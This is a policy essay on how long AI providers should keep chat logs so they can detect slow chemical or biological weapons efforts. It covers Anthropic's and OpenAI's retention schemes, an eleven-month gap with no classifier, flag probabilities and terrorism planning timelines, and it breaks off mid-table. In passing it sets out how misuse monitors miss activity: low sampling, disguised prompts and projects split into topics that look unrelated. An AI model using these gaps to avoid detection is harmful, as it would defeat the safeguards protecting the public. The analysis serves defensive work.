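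The ARC Prize Foundation runs a well-known set of AI tests. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Deleting the questions thirty days later would not have removed the risk, since a test can lose its value the first time its questions leak.

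Regulated industries had the most trouble. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts how companies store personal data but does not ban storing it for a month, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR is too sweeping. But a law firm that has promised its clients that no supplier will keep their files still can't use Fable 5 under the standard rule.

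OpenAI, by contrast, said in August 2026 that it could offer its most advanced models with ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without showing OpenAI the text. About two weeks later, in September, Anthropic temporarily restored ZDR for eligible Fable customers until its system of customer-held logs, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is available. It had consulted more than 100 customers, many of whom understood the safety value of storage but found it difficult to accept.

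The offer is narrower than the headline of Willing's article suggests. It covers Fable but not Mythos, and only for a customer's internal business applications. However, some companies that build products on Claude may pass it on to their business customers. Real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

Those limits are sensible. The users of an internal application are mostly employees rather than strangers, and Mythos users, who face the fewest safeguards, are still logged. But the offer undercuts Anthropic's best argument for the rule, because someone who steals a key from one of these customers will once again leave no stored text unless a classifier flags something. Anthropic waived storage for some customers in September, a month after calling it essential. It may have decided that its real-time classifiers could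 manage the risk for a few months, or that it could not afford to lose the business.

It is also unclear whether the thirty-day period will still apply once customers hold the logs. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* expects Anthropic to require the same period on customers' servers, but The Stack reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If they can choose, some will probably keep logs for less than a month. Others, such as banks that have to keep many business records for years, might keep them for much longer.

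## The view that logs should last as long as weapons efforts do

A bank that stored its Claude logs for years would have a record long enough to cover a slow weapons effort from the first question to the last. No provider in the earlier table keeps such a record by default for unflagged API traffic. On one view, providers should keep one themselves, storing full prompts and answers for between six months and two years. That range is meant to match the pace of past weapons efforts, though some took longer.

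The case for this view rests mainly on an inference from other fields that keep records for a year or more, and on one long safeguard failure at Anthropic. The blogger at ai.rud.is makes the most direct comparison, calling Anthropic's reasoning a standard argument for keeping telemetry (the routine records that computers produce about their own activity), because a detector that looks at single events misses campaigns. The blogger was discussing a thirty-day rule, but the argument gives no obvious reason to stop at thirty days.

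### What the extra months would add

The hypothetical person described earlier sends one relevant request a week for 26 weeks, which makes 325 possible pairs of requests. Any two requests might be alarming only when someone reads them together. A detector with a thirty-day observation window can compare requests up to four weeks apart, which covers 94 of the pairs, or 29 percent. A ninety-day window covers 72 percent, and a six-month window covers all of them.

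These numbers may overstate how much the distant pairs add. Someone who asks for help with a failed step in month six usually has to explain what they have done so far, so the last month of requests may contain much of the history. Long windows matter more when someone splits the project into topics that look unrelated, for example by asking about buying equipment in March and about laboratory methods in August.

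Longer logs also produce more coincidences. An ordinary user who sends ten requests a day produces 300 requests in thirty days, or about 45,000 pairs. In a year, that becomes 3,650 requests and 6.7 million pairs, so a detector has about 150 times as many chances to find an alarming combination by accident. A provider could reduce this problem by comparing only requests that are already slightly worrying, but then it would miss requests that look entirely ordinary.

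A month of logs can be enough to find a project that is still under way. According to The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a sweep of thirty days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. The sweep found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But institutions probably use a model far more often than one person with a secret project does, and a thirty-day sweep can't show when any of the work began.

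Reconstructing an effort after an arrest requires longer logs than linking requests does, because the provider keeps deleting old records until the police contact it. If an effort lasts six months and the arrest comes four months after the last request, a six-month log would hold only the effort's final two months, and the provider would need ten months of logs to have everything. Logs that last exactly as long as weapons efforts do would therefore be too short for this purpose, and the two-year end of the range is easier to defend than the six-month end.

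Investigators would want the log mainly to learn what the model supplied and whether anyone else was involved. They may get much of this from the suspect's devices or saved chats. The provider's copy matters most when the suspect has wiped them, as a careful person would.

### Eleven months without a biological classifier

Keeping logs longer would also let a provider rescan old traffic after discovering that a safeguard had failed, as Anthropic did with its contractors' 133 million unfiltered exchanges. The exchanges went unfiltered from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with biological classifiers, until April 2026. The failure affected all traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) and The Next Web trace it to a flag intended only for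 internal use.

Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent during the gap, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

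Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and it expects a weapons effort to need weeks of help. But it also raised its February assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms. It now thinks similar undiscovered failures are more likely to exist elsewhere.

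The search is decent evidence against blatant misuse by ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence about the red-teamers. The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic accepts that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and adds that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have had an ideal excuse for asking dangerous questions. If exactly one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8 percent chance of including it.

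Anthropic also seems to have searched for dangerous messages rather than tracking each person's messages over time. Neither The Next Web nor Clubic mentions any attempt to group the transcripts by contractor. A slow effort could consist of many short, unremarkable conversations by the same person, so the shortness of the conversations is only partly reassuring. Anthropic had eleven months of text and could have checked for this pattern. According to these accounts, it used the text for a rescan, which requires old logs but not a long observation window.

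thezvi is less struck by the mistake itself than by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. The review also suggests that a person who claims to have got past the classifiers may simply have found a route that the classifiers never covered, and not a jailbreak. If so, providers should expect to learn of some failures many months late. That is a reason for long logs even if every weapons effort were short.

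### What thirty-day deletion would have left

This search could not have used old classifier scores instead of the stored text, because none existed. Anthropic presumably kept the transcripts because it uses human feedback to train its models, not because it expected to search them for misuse.

The table shows roughly how much of the traffic Anthropic could have searched under other retention periods. It assumes, for illustration, that the gap lasted 334 days and that contractors sent the same amount of traffic each day. In the middle column, Anthropic stops deleting logs on the day the gap closes. In the last column, it keeps deleting them as usual and starts the search sixty days later.

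| Retention period | Deletion stops as the gap closes | Search starts 60 days later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 million exchanges (9%) | None |
| 90 days | 36 million (27%) | 12 million (9%) |
| 180 days | 72 million (54%) | 48 million (36%) |
| 365 days | All 133 million | 121 million (91%) |
| 2 years | All 133 million | All 133 million |

A delay of sixty days is plausible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30, about two months or more after the gap closed. Unless Anthropic used the model internally before its release, all of the affected traffic was more than thirty days old when the search took place.

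A company with thirty-day logs would probably suspend deletion as soon as it found such a problem, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that case, Anthropic would have had five or six of the 62 transcripts, if they were evenly spread. It could have said almost nothing about the first ten months, and could only have guessed how 50,000 people had used an unguarded model.

Some failures can be investigated with logs kept for a much shorter time. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifier to block answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reviewed the logs. A thirty-day log would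 have covered the whole period of access to Mythos Preview, as long as the tip came within about two weeks of the end of that period.

Another of Anthropic's searches shows why a provider may need to keep logs even after searching them. Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts the scan had missed, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. If it had deleted its test records after thirty days, or even right after the first scan, it would not have found the January incident. But these were internal and test transcripts, so keeping them did not expose customers' private lives.

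Long storage can also make up for thin monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitors check only 0.2 percent of some kinds of internal traffic, and ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all occurred in traffic sampled at that rate. A provider that keeps the other 99.8 percent can at least review it later. Anthropic appears to accept this reasoning for its own operations. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, it plans to centralise and keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and misconduct by insiders. That plan covers the company's own work and does not establish that customers' chats should be treated the same way.

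### Record-keeping rules elsewhere

Several other fields already keep records for longer than a month.

| Rule or service | What the record contains | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors | A professional buyer's identity, trade and intended use | 18 months |
| US guidance on synthetic DNA orders (2010) | The customer, the DNA sequence and delivery details | At least 8 years |
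| US memorandum M-21-31, most system logs | Activity on federal computer systems | 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage |
| US memorandum M-21-31, full packet capture | The network traffic itself | 72 hours |
| Microsoft's standard audit log | Actions by users and administrators | 180 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatically recorded events | At least 6 months |

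Explosives precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives. Since February 2021, an EU regulation has required sellers of the restricted ones to ask professional buyers who they are and what they want the chemical for. The answers are kept to check compliance and to help prevent and detect the illegal manufacture of explosives. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, so the authorities do not depend on the stored records for their first warning. The records are for inspections and investigations, so they serve more to review past sales than to detect new threats.

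The 2010 guidance on synthetic DNA based its eight-year period for keeping records on the time limit for prosecuting certain terrorism offences in the United States. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, asks its members to keep records for the same period. Both the guidance and the consortium's request are voluntary, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for a rewrite of the newer federal framework for screening DNA orders. The guidance's reasoning, applied to AI, would require keeping logs for well over two years, because it bases the period on how late a prosecution can start rather than on how long the crime takes.

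The closest parallel is cybersecurity, where intruders can stay in a network for months and defenders often find them late. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31 in August 2021, after Russian hackers used tampered SolarWinds software updates to get into federal networks, where they stayed for months. The memorandum describes logs as essential for detecting and investigating such intrusions and repairing the damage. Agencies struggled to comply. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had not met the logging requirements on time.

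In 2023, a China-based group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. The State Department noticed because it paid for a more detailed audit log than many customers had. After the intrusion, Microsoft gave ordinary customers more of that detail and raised the standard log retention period from 90 to 180 days.

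The theft of the signing key is a less famous part of the Storm-0558 case, but it is better evidence for long logs. Microsoft's leading theory was that the key had leaked after a system crash in April 2021, more than two years before the discovery. Microsoft no longer had logs that could confirm the theft, and later acknowledged that it had never found a crash file containing the key. Even its new retention period of 180 days would have covered less than a quarter of that gap.

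The EU AI Act is the only one of these rules written for AI, but its logging duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, and most general chat falls outside it. The logs are for tracing how a system worked, identifying risks and monitoring it in use. They must be kept for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for systems in those fields.

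### How far the comparison goes

A year of chats may show that a farmer is ill, in debt and thinking of leaving a marriage, whereas a precursor record may show only that the farmer bought fertiliser. Everyone in a seller's file also bought something on a short list of dangerous chemicals, while almost no one in a chat log has asked about a weapon. Courts have limited the blanket retention of phone and internet records, which reveal less than the words people write.

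An AI provider that copied the precursor rule faithfully would keep only requests on a short list of sensitive subjects, perhaps for eighteen months, and delete the rest on the usual schedule. This would be far less intrusive than keeping everything. But the provider would need a working classifier to decide which requests to keep, and Anthropic didn't have one during its eleven-month gap. This narrower rule is easier to justify, but it would have failed in the best-documented case for long retention.

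The security rules also support long storage of activity records more than long storage of text. M-21-31 requires agencies to keep records of activity for many months but the traffic itself for only three days. Microsoft's audit log can show that someone opened an email without storing another copy of its contents. The comparison with telemetry on ai.rud.is is therefore a better argument for keeping a record that a request happened than for keeping its words. DNA orders are the exception because the record includes the sequence, but a sequence reveals little about the customer's life outside the laboratory.

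Keeping full text for a long time is easiest to defend when a provider has given people unusual access for their work. Anthropic's contractors were paid to talk to its models on a platform built for that purpose, and scientists with exemptions from its biology classifiers have already had to explain who they are and what they do. A drug company could still reasonably object, since its scientists' prompts may describe unpublished research. The company might accept a year of logs if it held them itself.

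## The view that warning signals should outlast the text

An AI provider could divide its logs roughly as US federal agencies do under M-21-31, keeping records of activity much longer than content. It would delete most prompts and answers after about a month, keep flagged ones for a year or two, and keep its classifiers' output even longer. On this view, a month of logs is too short to catch a slow weapons effort, but a provider can keep a record that something worrying happened without keeping everything its customers wrote.

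Derived signals differ in how much of a conversation they preserve. A score is a number, such as 40 out of 100 for biological risk, and a category adds the subject. A summary might record that the user asked how to grow a virus and mentioned a vaccine. Summaries are the most useful to an investigator but also the most intrusive, since even a one-line summary of a chat about an illness reveals the illness.

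A hash, a short code computed from the text, preserves much less. When customers with zero data retention (ZDR) turn on prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing repeated text, Anthropic temporarily stores hashes of their prompts. Comparing hashes can show that someone sent the same text twice, but not that two different questions belong to one project.

### From request to review

Anthropic's retention periods illustrate the compromise: it keeps flagged text for up to two years and scores for up to seven. In a hypothetical case, someone uses an ordinary API account to send a request on March 1, 2027, and a classifier scores it 85, above the flagging threshold of 80. Anthropic may then keep the text until March 2029 and the score until March 2034. If a request sent from the same account on March 15 scores 40, it isn't flagged, and Anthropic deletes the text by April 14.

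The flag also becomes part of the account's history. A provider can count an account's flags, compare their subjects and dates, and decide whether someone should review the account. If the account gets another flag in November, a reviewer can go back to the March 1 request, which ordinary deletion would have removed by the end of March. The reviewer can read the two requests together and close the case or recommend a ban.

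After March 2029, only the score is left. Someone reviewing the account in 2031 would see that a classifier had scored a request at 85, but could not check whether the classifier was right. The score might slightly strengthen a newer suspicion, but on its own it is nearly worthless. It is also unfair to an innocent user, who cannot explain a request that nobody can read any more.

For slow misuse, the larger problem is requests that score too low to be flagged, such as a 40. Anthropic's seven-year retention period covers only scores from flagged chats, so an account's history may include an occasional 85 but none of the 40s. A long run of 40s may be the only pattern a careful person leaves. A provider could fix this by keeping every score, which would take almost no space because each entry is just a number and a date. It would then have years of records on every customer, including the great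 majority who did nothing wrong, although those records would reveal far less than their prompts.

### The chance of at least one flag

Suppose that a weapons effort leaves 12 traces and that a classifier has an independent 10 percent chance of flagging each one. The chance that it misses all 12 is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent, so it would flag at least one trace in about 72 percent of such efforts, even though it misses nine traces in ten. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the chance of flagging each trace. At 5 percent, the classifier would flag at least one trace in 46 percent of efforts, and at 1 percent, in only 11 percent.

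A flag cannot restore text that the provider has already deleted. Suppose the 12 traces come two weeks apart and the provider deletes unflagged text after thirty days. If it keeps only the flagged requests, it will save an average of 1.2 of the 12 traces. If it stops deleting anything from the account after the first flag, it will save the flagged request, the two before it and all the later ones. That raises the average to 6.7, counting efforts that never get a flag as zero. But if the first flag comes on the eighth request, the provider will already have deleted the first five.

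The difference between 1.2 and 6.7 is a strong argument for suspending deletion across an account as soon as the account gets a serious flag. Anthropic's exception to thirty-day deletion covers data that its systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep, but it does not mention the rest of a flagged account's traffic.

The assumption that the flags are independent is probably wrong, because the same person writes all 12 requests, perhaps with the same cover story, and the same classifier reads them. Suppose the classifier catches 20 percent of the traces left by half of these people and none of the traces left by the other half. The average chance per trace is still 10 percent, but the chance of at least one flag falls from 72 to 47 percent. If the classifier always flagged either all of a person's traces or none, the chance would be only 10 percent.

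Differences between the requests have the opposite effect. If one trace has a 65 percent chance of a flag and the other 11 have a 5 percent chance each, the average is again 10 percent, but the chance of at least one flag rises to 80 percent. The compromise therefore works best when an otherwise ordinary-looking project includes one revealing request, and real-time blocking relies on much the same assumption about projects.

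Longer histories also contain more mistaken flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of a toxicologist's requests, and the toxicologist sends ten a day. After six months, the chance of at least one flag is about 83 percent, higher than the chance for the weapons effort. The provider would have to consider how many flags an account has, how serious they are and how close together they came, or have someone read the text before deleting it.

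### What a score loses

A score from March reflects what the classifier could recognise at the time. Suppose someone disguised a dangerous prompt well enough to score 5, and a better classifier released in September would have scored it 90. If the provider has deleted the text, the new classifier can't score it, and a search for high scores will miss the prompt. Old scores are least reliable when a provider learns that its classifier has been failing, which is when it most needs to look back.

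A provider will probably replace its classifier several times in seven years, and scores from different classifiers may not be comparable. A score of 40 from 2027 may not mean the same as a 40 from 2031. The provider could run the old and new classifiers on the same month of traffic and record how their scores correspond. This would help it compare scores on average, but it would not correct the scores of particular prompts that the old classifier scored wrongly.

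Categories have a similar limit. If a provider decides in 2028 to track suspicious purchasing, it can't sort requests it has already deleted into the new category. Summaries are more useful because the provider can run a new classifier on them, but it will find only the details that the old system included.

### Who holds the text

How long the text is kept is a separate question from who holds it. A customer such as a bank could keep its own logs for ten years, or an AI company could keep them for a day. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built systems that leave the text under the customer's control and send the AI company only a signal.

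OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19, 2026. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much original content a provider needs beyond its signals. He said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Most of that difference disappeared when Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September.

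| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the text | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | The customer's own cloud storage |
| Holder of the keys | Customer | Customer |
| What the AI company receives | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and monitoring metadata |
| Who reviews flagged text | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
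| Required storage period | Not stated in the preview or API documentation | 30 days |
| Observation window | Not stated in the preview or API documentation | A "rolling window" of unstated length |
| Status in early December 2026 | Rollout began in September | Public beta since November 23 |

In the ZDR version of PSP, the customer sets up and controls the storage, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes systems that discard the data after analysis and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. This is the purest form of the idea that signals should outlast the text, although the customer may still have a copy of the text.

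In the other version, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. According to the August preview, the customer controls the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. OpenAI's API documentation nonetheless allows human review if the law requires it, but doesn't explain how staff would read the text. According to the documentation, OpenAI may also retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. If the sample were one request in ten and a person sent one relevant request a week for 26 weeks, OpenAI would retain two or three of them on average, unless something triggered a flag.

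OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). It is for eligible business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

EFS moves each prompt and answer into customer-owned storage on Amazon's or Google's cloud. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then search the traffic for signs of serious misuse, which Anthropic says include cyberattacks, stolen credentials and attempts to develop biological capabilities.

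When the software flags transcripts, it creates a Safety Case. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the case contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' identification numbers, but no text. The customer's security team uses the numbers to look up the transcripts. This makes a Safety Case a much more useful derived signal than a bare score, for as long as the customer keeps the transcripts.

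On Amazon Bedrock and on Google's own service for Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

### How far back the systems look

Neither company has announced a clear figure for its observation window. OpenAI told Axios that it needs some context over time to detect risks, but did not say how much. Its API documentation refers customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper on PSP, which are the most likely places to find a figure.

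Anthropic has been a little more specific. Bloomberg's Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and answers for thirty days, so the June rule still applies now that the data is stored on customers' servers. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software would run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. This could mean that each scan takes fifteen minutes or covers fifteen minutes of traffic. Fifteen minutes of traffic would be far too little to connect requests sent a week apart. Sholto Douglas's remark in August about "hours or days of behaviour" also suggests a window shorter than the full month.

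When customers store their own logs, the AI company no longer builds up an archive of their secrets, which weakens one of the main objections to longer retention. Anthropic could have asked customers to keep a year of logs on their own servers, but it kept the thirty-day requirement. Many customers would probably have refused a longer one. A customer that keeps its logs for longer could search them after a tip, but Anthropic has not publicly committed to having its software scan the older ones.

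### When the customer is the misuser

Both systems send the more detailed warning to the customer. This makes sense if an employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen a key, because the customer will want to stop the misuse. It makes much less sense if the customer is the misuser, such as a small company run by someone trying to obtain a weapon, because the alert would then go to the suspect, who also controls the evidence.

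The companies' designs offer a partial answer. Each AI company gets its own alert, so a dishonest customer cannot be the only party that knows about a problem. OpenAI can use its signal to decide whether to act against the account without first getting the text from the customer. Both companies restrict these systems to eligible customers. The customers that helped Anthropic develop EFS include the largest US banks, which are unlikely to be fronts for a weapons effort. A newly founded biotechnology company would be a more realistic concern, and the protection then depends on how carefully the AI company checks it.

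OpenAI can also move a customer to Safety Retention, which allows OpenAI staff to read flagged text. That would help an investigation more than another category label. But OpenAI promises to notify affected customers in writing beforehand, so a guilty customer would know to stop. Safety Retention preserves only flagged text, and OpenAI would have no copy of what the customer sent before the change.

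### Investigating an alert

A vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack could trigger the label "biological, high severity", and an AI company that holds only the label can't tell which one did. Gogia told CBINEWS that the design is feasible because security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation, but that verifying an alert is hard. Gogia also described PSP as a way to detect misuse, not a forensic record, and noted that OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

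Both companies leave verification to the customer, which has the text and knows what its employees are supposed to be doing. Many of Anthropic's customers asked for this, because strict rules govern who may see their legal files, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. A bank's security team may well judge cases of stolen keys and misbehaving AI agents better than an outsider would.

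It is less clear that the same team could recognise dangerous biology. A bank's analysts know about fraud and network intrusions, but they might understand little about a request to grow a virus beyond the alert's label. Smaller customers may have nobody to ask. Help Net Security warns regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue themselves. If an alert goes unread for a month, the transcripts it refers to could already have been deleted. The customer reports back to Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot check the report against the text.

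Customer storage also makes it harder to connect activity at different organisations. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that PSP should help with, but doesn't explain in its preview whether the system can compare text held by separate customers under separate keys. If it can't, OpenAI would have to connect the activity from the labels alone, and two biological alerts in the same week would be weak evidence that one person was responsible for both.

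The AI company also loses material for improving its classifiers. Anthropic had wanted stored traffic partly to find new jailbreaks and correct mistaken blocks. Under EFS it promises not to train models or classifiers on the stored text, so it learns about its mistakes mainly from what customers choose to report.

### Software that can still read the text

Software has to decrypt and read a conversation to scan it, wherever the customer stores it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't see it. The article also noted in August that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the exact criteria for deciding that something is unsafe. A customer with patient records may reasonably worry that the company will later change what the software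 looks for, or that an attacker will take control of the software.

Anthropic restricts that access so that only automated monitoring systems can read the conversations, and the customer sets the access policies and keeps the audit logs. Anthropic does not run the software on Bedrock or Google's service. Despite these restrictions, the customer still has to trust whoever runs it.

OpenAI wants hardware to provide some of that trust. On November 25 it announced a pilot of Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted while a model processes them inside isolated hardware. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, outsiders can verify the security of that hardware through a process called attestation. Private Inference is part of the same package as PSP, but it protects the model's own processing, and only a small group of customers has it so far.

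Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building such technology, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that it can offer stronger and more auditable guarantees than a company's policy alone, but also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially awkward for misuse detection because attestation can show only that a particular program is running. Every new classifier changes that program, and someone then has to check that the new version doesn't do more than it should. Once a customer accepts the new version, it could in principle rescan every prompt still in the customer's storage, which would be impossible if only old scores had been kept. Anthropic's current rule requires the customer to keep only thirty days of prompts.

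## How long past weapons efforts took

Thirty days of prompt logs would have covered the entire buying stage of one past weapons plot, but less than a fiftieth of another group's programme. Both predate AI chatbots, as do nearly all the efforts whose length researchers have measured. The evidence is much better for bombings and shootings than for chemical and biological weapons. No known published dataset records how long each chemical or biological plot took, so estimates of their pace rely on a few well-documented cases and on studies of terrorism in general.

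### When an effort starts and ends

In June 2018, German police arrested a Tunisian man in Cologne who had made the poison ricin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tunisian man allegedly made ricin for German attack, prosecutor says* (2018), prosecutors believed he started ordering materials in mid-May, which makes the effort about four weeks long. But Florian Flade's account for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, dates the man's first contact with Islamic State supporters to autumn 2017. The effort took between six and nine months if counted from then.

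The same problem affects averages across many cases. In *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents*, Smith, Damphousse and Roberts (2006) studied selected terrorist groups in the United States from 1980 to 2002. Planning for a specific attack began two to three months beforehand on average, but the average time from a group's first known planning meeting to the attack was 1,205 days, or more than three years.

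For deciding how long to keep AI logs, the best point to start timing a past weapons effort is the person's first inquiry about a weapon. Joining an extremist group is too early, since most members never try to get one. The first purchase is too late, because people usually ask questions before they spend money. However, inquiries often leave no record, so researchers can date them much less reliably than purchases, which leave receipts.

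The end of an effort is easier to date than the start, but researchers still have to choose which event to count as the end. Most use the day of the attack, or the planned day if the plot failed. Strictly, an effort to acquire a weapon ends earlier, when the person has it, and some people then wait before attacking. An arrest cuts the effort short, so the Cologne figures cover only the time until the police arrested the man, who might have needed several more weeks.

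### What the studies found

The best dataset is the American Terrorism Study, built mostly from federal court records. *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021) uses it to match 2,354 dated preparatory acts to 272 incidents between 1980 and October 2016, including plots that failed or were stopped by police. The median planning period was 108 days, but a few very long plots raised the mean to 310. The longest lasted 2,438 days, nearly seven years. About a quarter took 20 days or less, and another quarter took at least 286 days.

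These figures depend heavily on who is in the sample. Half of the environmental extremists' attacks took 20 days or less to plan, while 56 percent of far-left attacks took at least 286 days. About 56 percent of lone offenders' plots took 95 days or less, compared with 36 percent of plots involving four or more people.

The choice of weapon mattered even more. Smith and colleagues sorted incidents by sophistication, and their top category includes biological weapons, projectile weapons and aircraft. Only 6 percent of these incidents took 20 days or less, and 41 percent took at least 286 days. If the rest were evenly spread between those limits, the median would be between seven and eight months. But the category holds about a third of all incidents, so only a few of them can have involved biological weapons.

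A year-long plot may have most of its activity near the end. The table shows how much of the recorded preparation took place within a given time before the attack or its planned date.

| Type of preparation | Within 30 days | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Dated acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 36% | 56% | 67% | 84% | 2,118 |
| Getting materials | 44% | 62% | 73% | 86% | 676 |
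| Watching the target | 42% | 63% | 74% | 88% | 201 |
| Gaining expertise | 26% | 45% | 58% | 76% | 168 |
| Recruiting people | 19% | 40% | 49% | 68% | 94 |

Smith and colleagues also give a figure of 44 percent for the final month, but that counts only acts from the final year.

The row on expertise is the most relevant to AI logs because people often gained their expertise through online research, the part of a plot that a chatbot could most easily take over. Acts of gaining expertise came early, so on the day of the attack a thirty-day log would have held about a quarter of them, compared with 44 percent of the acts of getting materials. A provider's log might therefore be less useful at the end of a plot than a shop's sales records for the same month. But the expertise figure rests on only 168 acts from 72 incidents, and some of those acts may have been training that no chatbot could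 provide.

Plots appeared much shorter in an earlier analysis. In 2008, Brent Smith reported in the journal of the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, that 72 percent of preparatory acts in 60 case studies fell within 30 days of the attack and 85 percent within three months. About half of those cases were environmental attacks, which people tend to plan quickly. The researchers also had far fewer dated acts then, 236 in all. International groups, which are probably more like those that would seek an unusual weapon, carried out 55 percent of their preparatory acts in the last 30 days and planned for 92 days on average. The institute's summaries also differ. *Terrorism Databases for Analysis* reports that the 2006 research found preparation began three to four months before an attack, a month more than the official abstract gives.

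Attacks with ordinary guns show how fast people can act when the weapon is easy to get. In *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, written for the FBI, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) examined police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, leaving out attacks that seemed spontaneous. They separated planning, such as choosing a target, from preparing, which meant obtaining guns, ammunition or other equipment. Of the 34 shooters whose planning time was known, 26 planned for a week or longer. Only 46 percent of those whose preparation time was known spent that long preparing, and 35 percent of all the shooters already owned a gun that they had apparently not bought for the attack. According to Police1, a news site for police officers, most planned for less than two months, although preparation could take up to a year.

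Lone terrorists seem to take longer. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) coded 198 details about each of 55 attackers and would-be attackers in Europe and North America. Most kinds of preparation began months or even years before the attack or arrest. Many started collecting weapons before they had chosen a target, so counting from the choice of target would miss part of the effort. But Schuurman and colleagues chose the cases with the most information about planning, which probably favours elaborate plots. They also used the earliest likely date when a source gave a range, and they advise readers to treat their timeline as suggestive.

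The FBI has also studied 52 lone-offender terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. The Department of Justice's summary covers mainly the offenders' backgrounds and what bystanders saw, and gives no durations. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that in a quarter of the cases at least one other person knew about the planning or preparation. Such a person might alert a provider while the plot was still under way, when even logs kept for a short time would contain something useful.

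### Four dated cases

The table shows which of the main dated events in four weapons efforts fall in the additional days covered by each log period (30, 90, 180 and 365 days), counting back from the attack or arrest. A dash means that none do, though the people involved may have been active throughout those days.

| Case and end date | Last 30 days | 31–90 days | 91–180 days | 181–365 days | Earlier |
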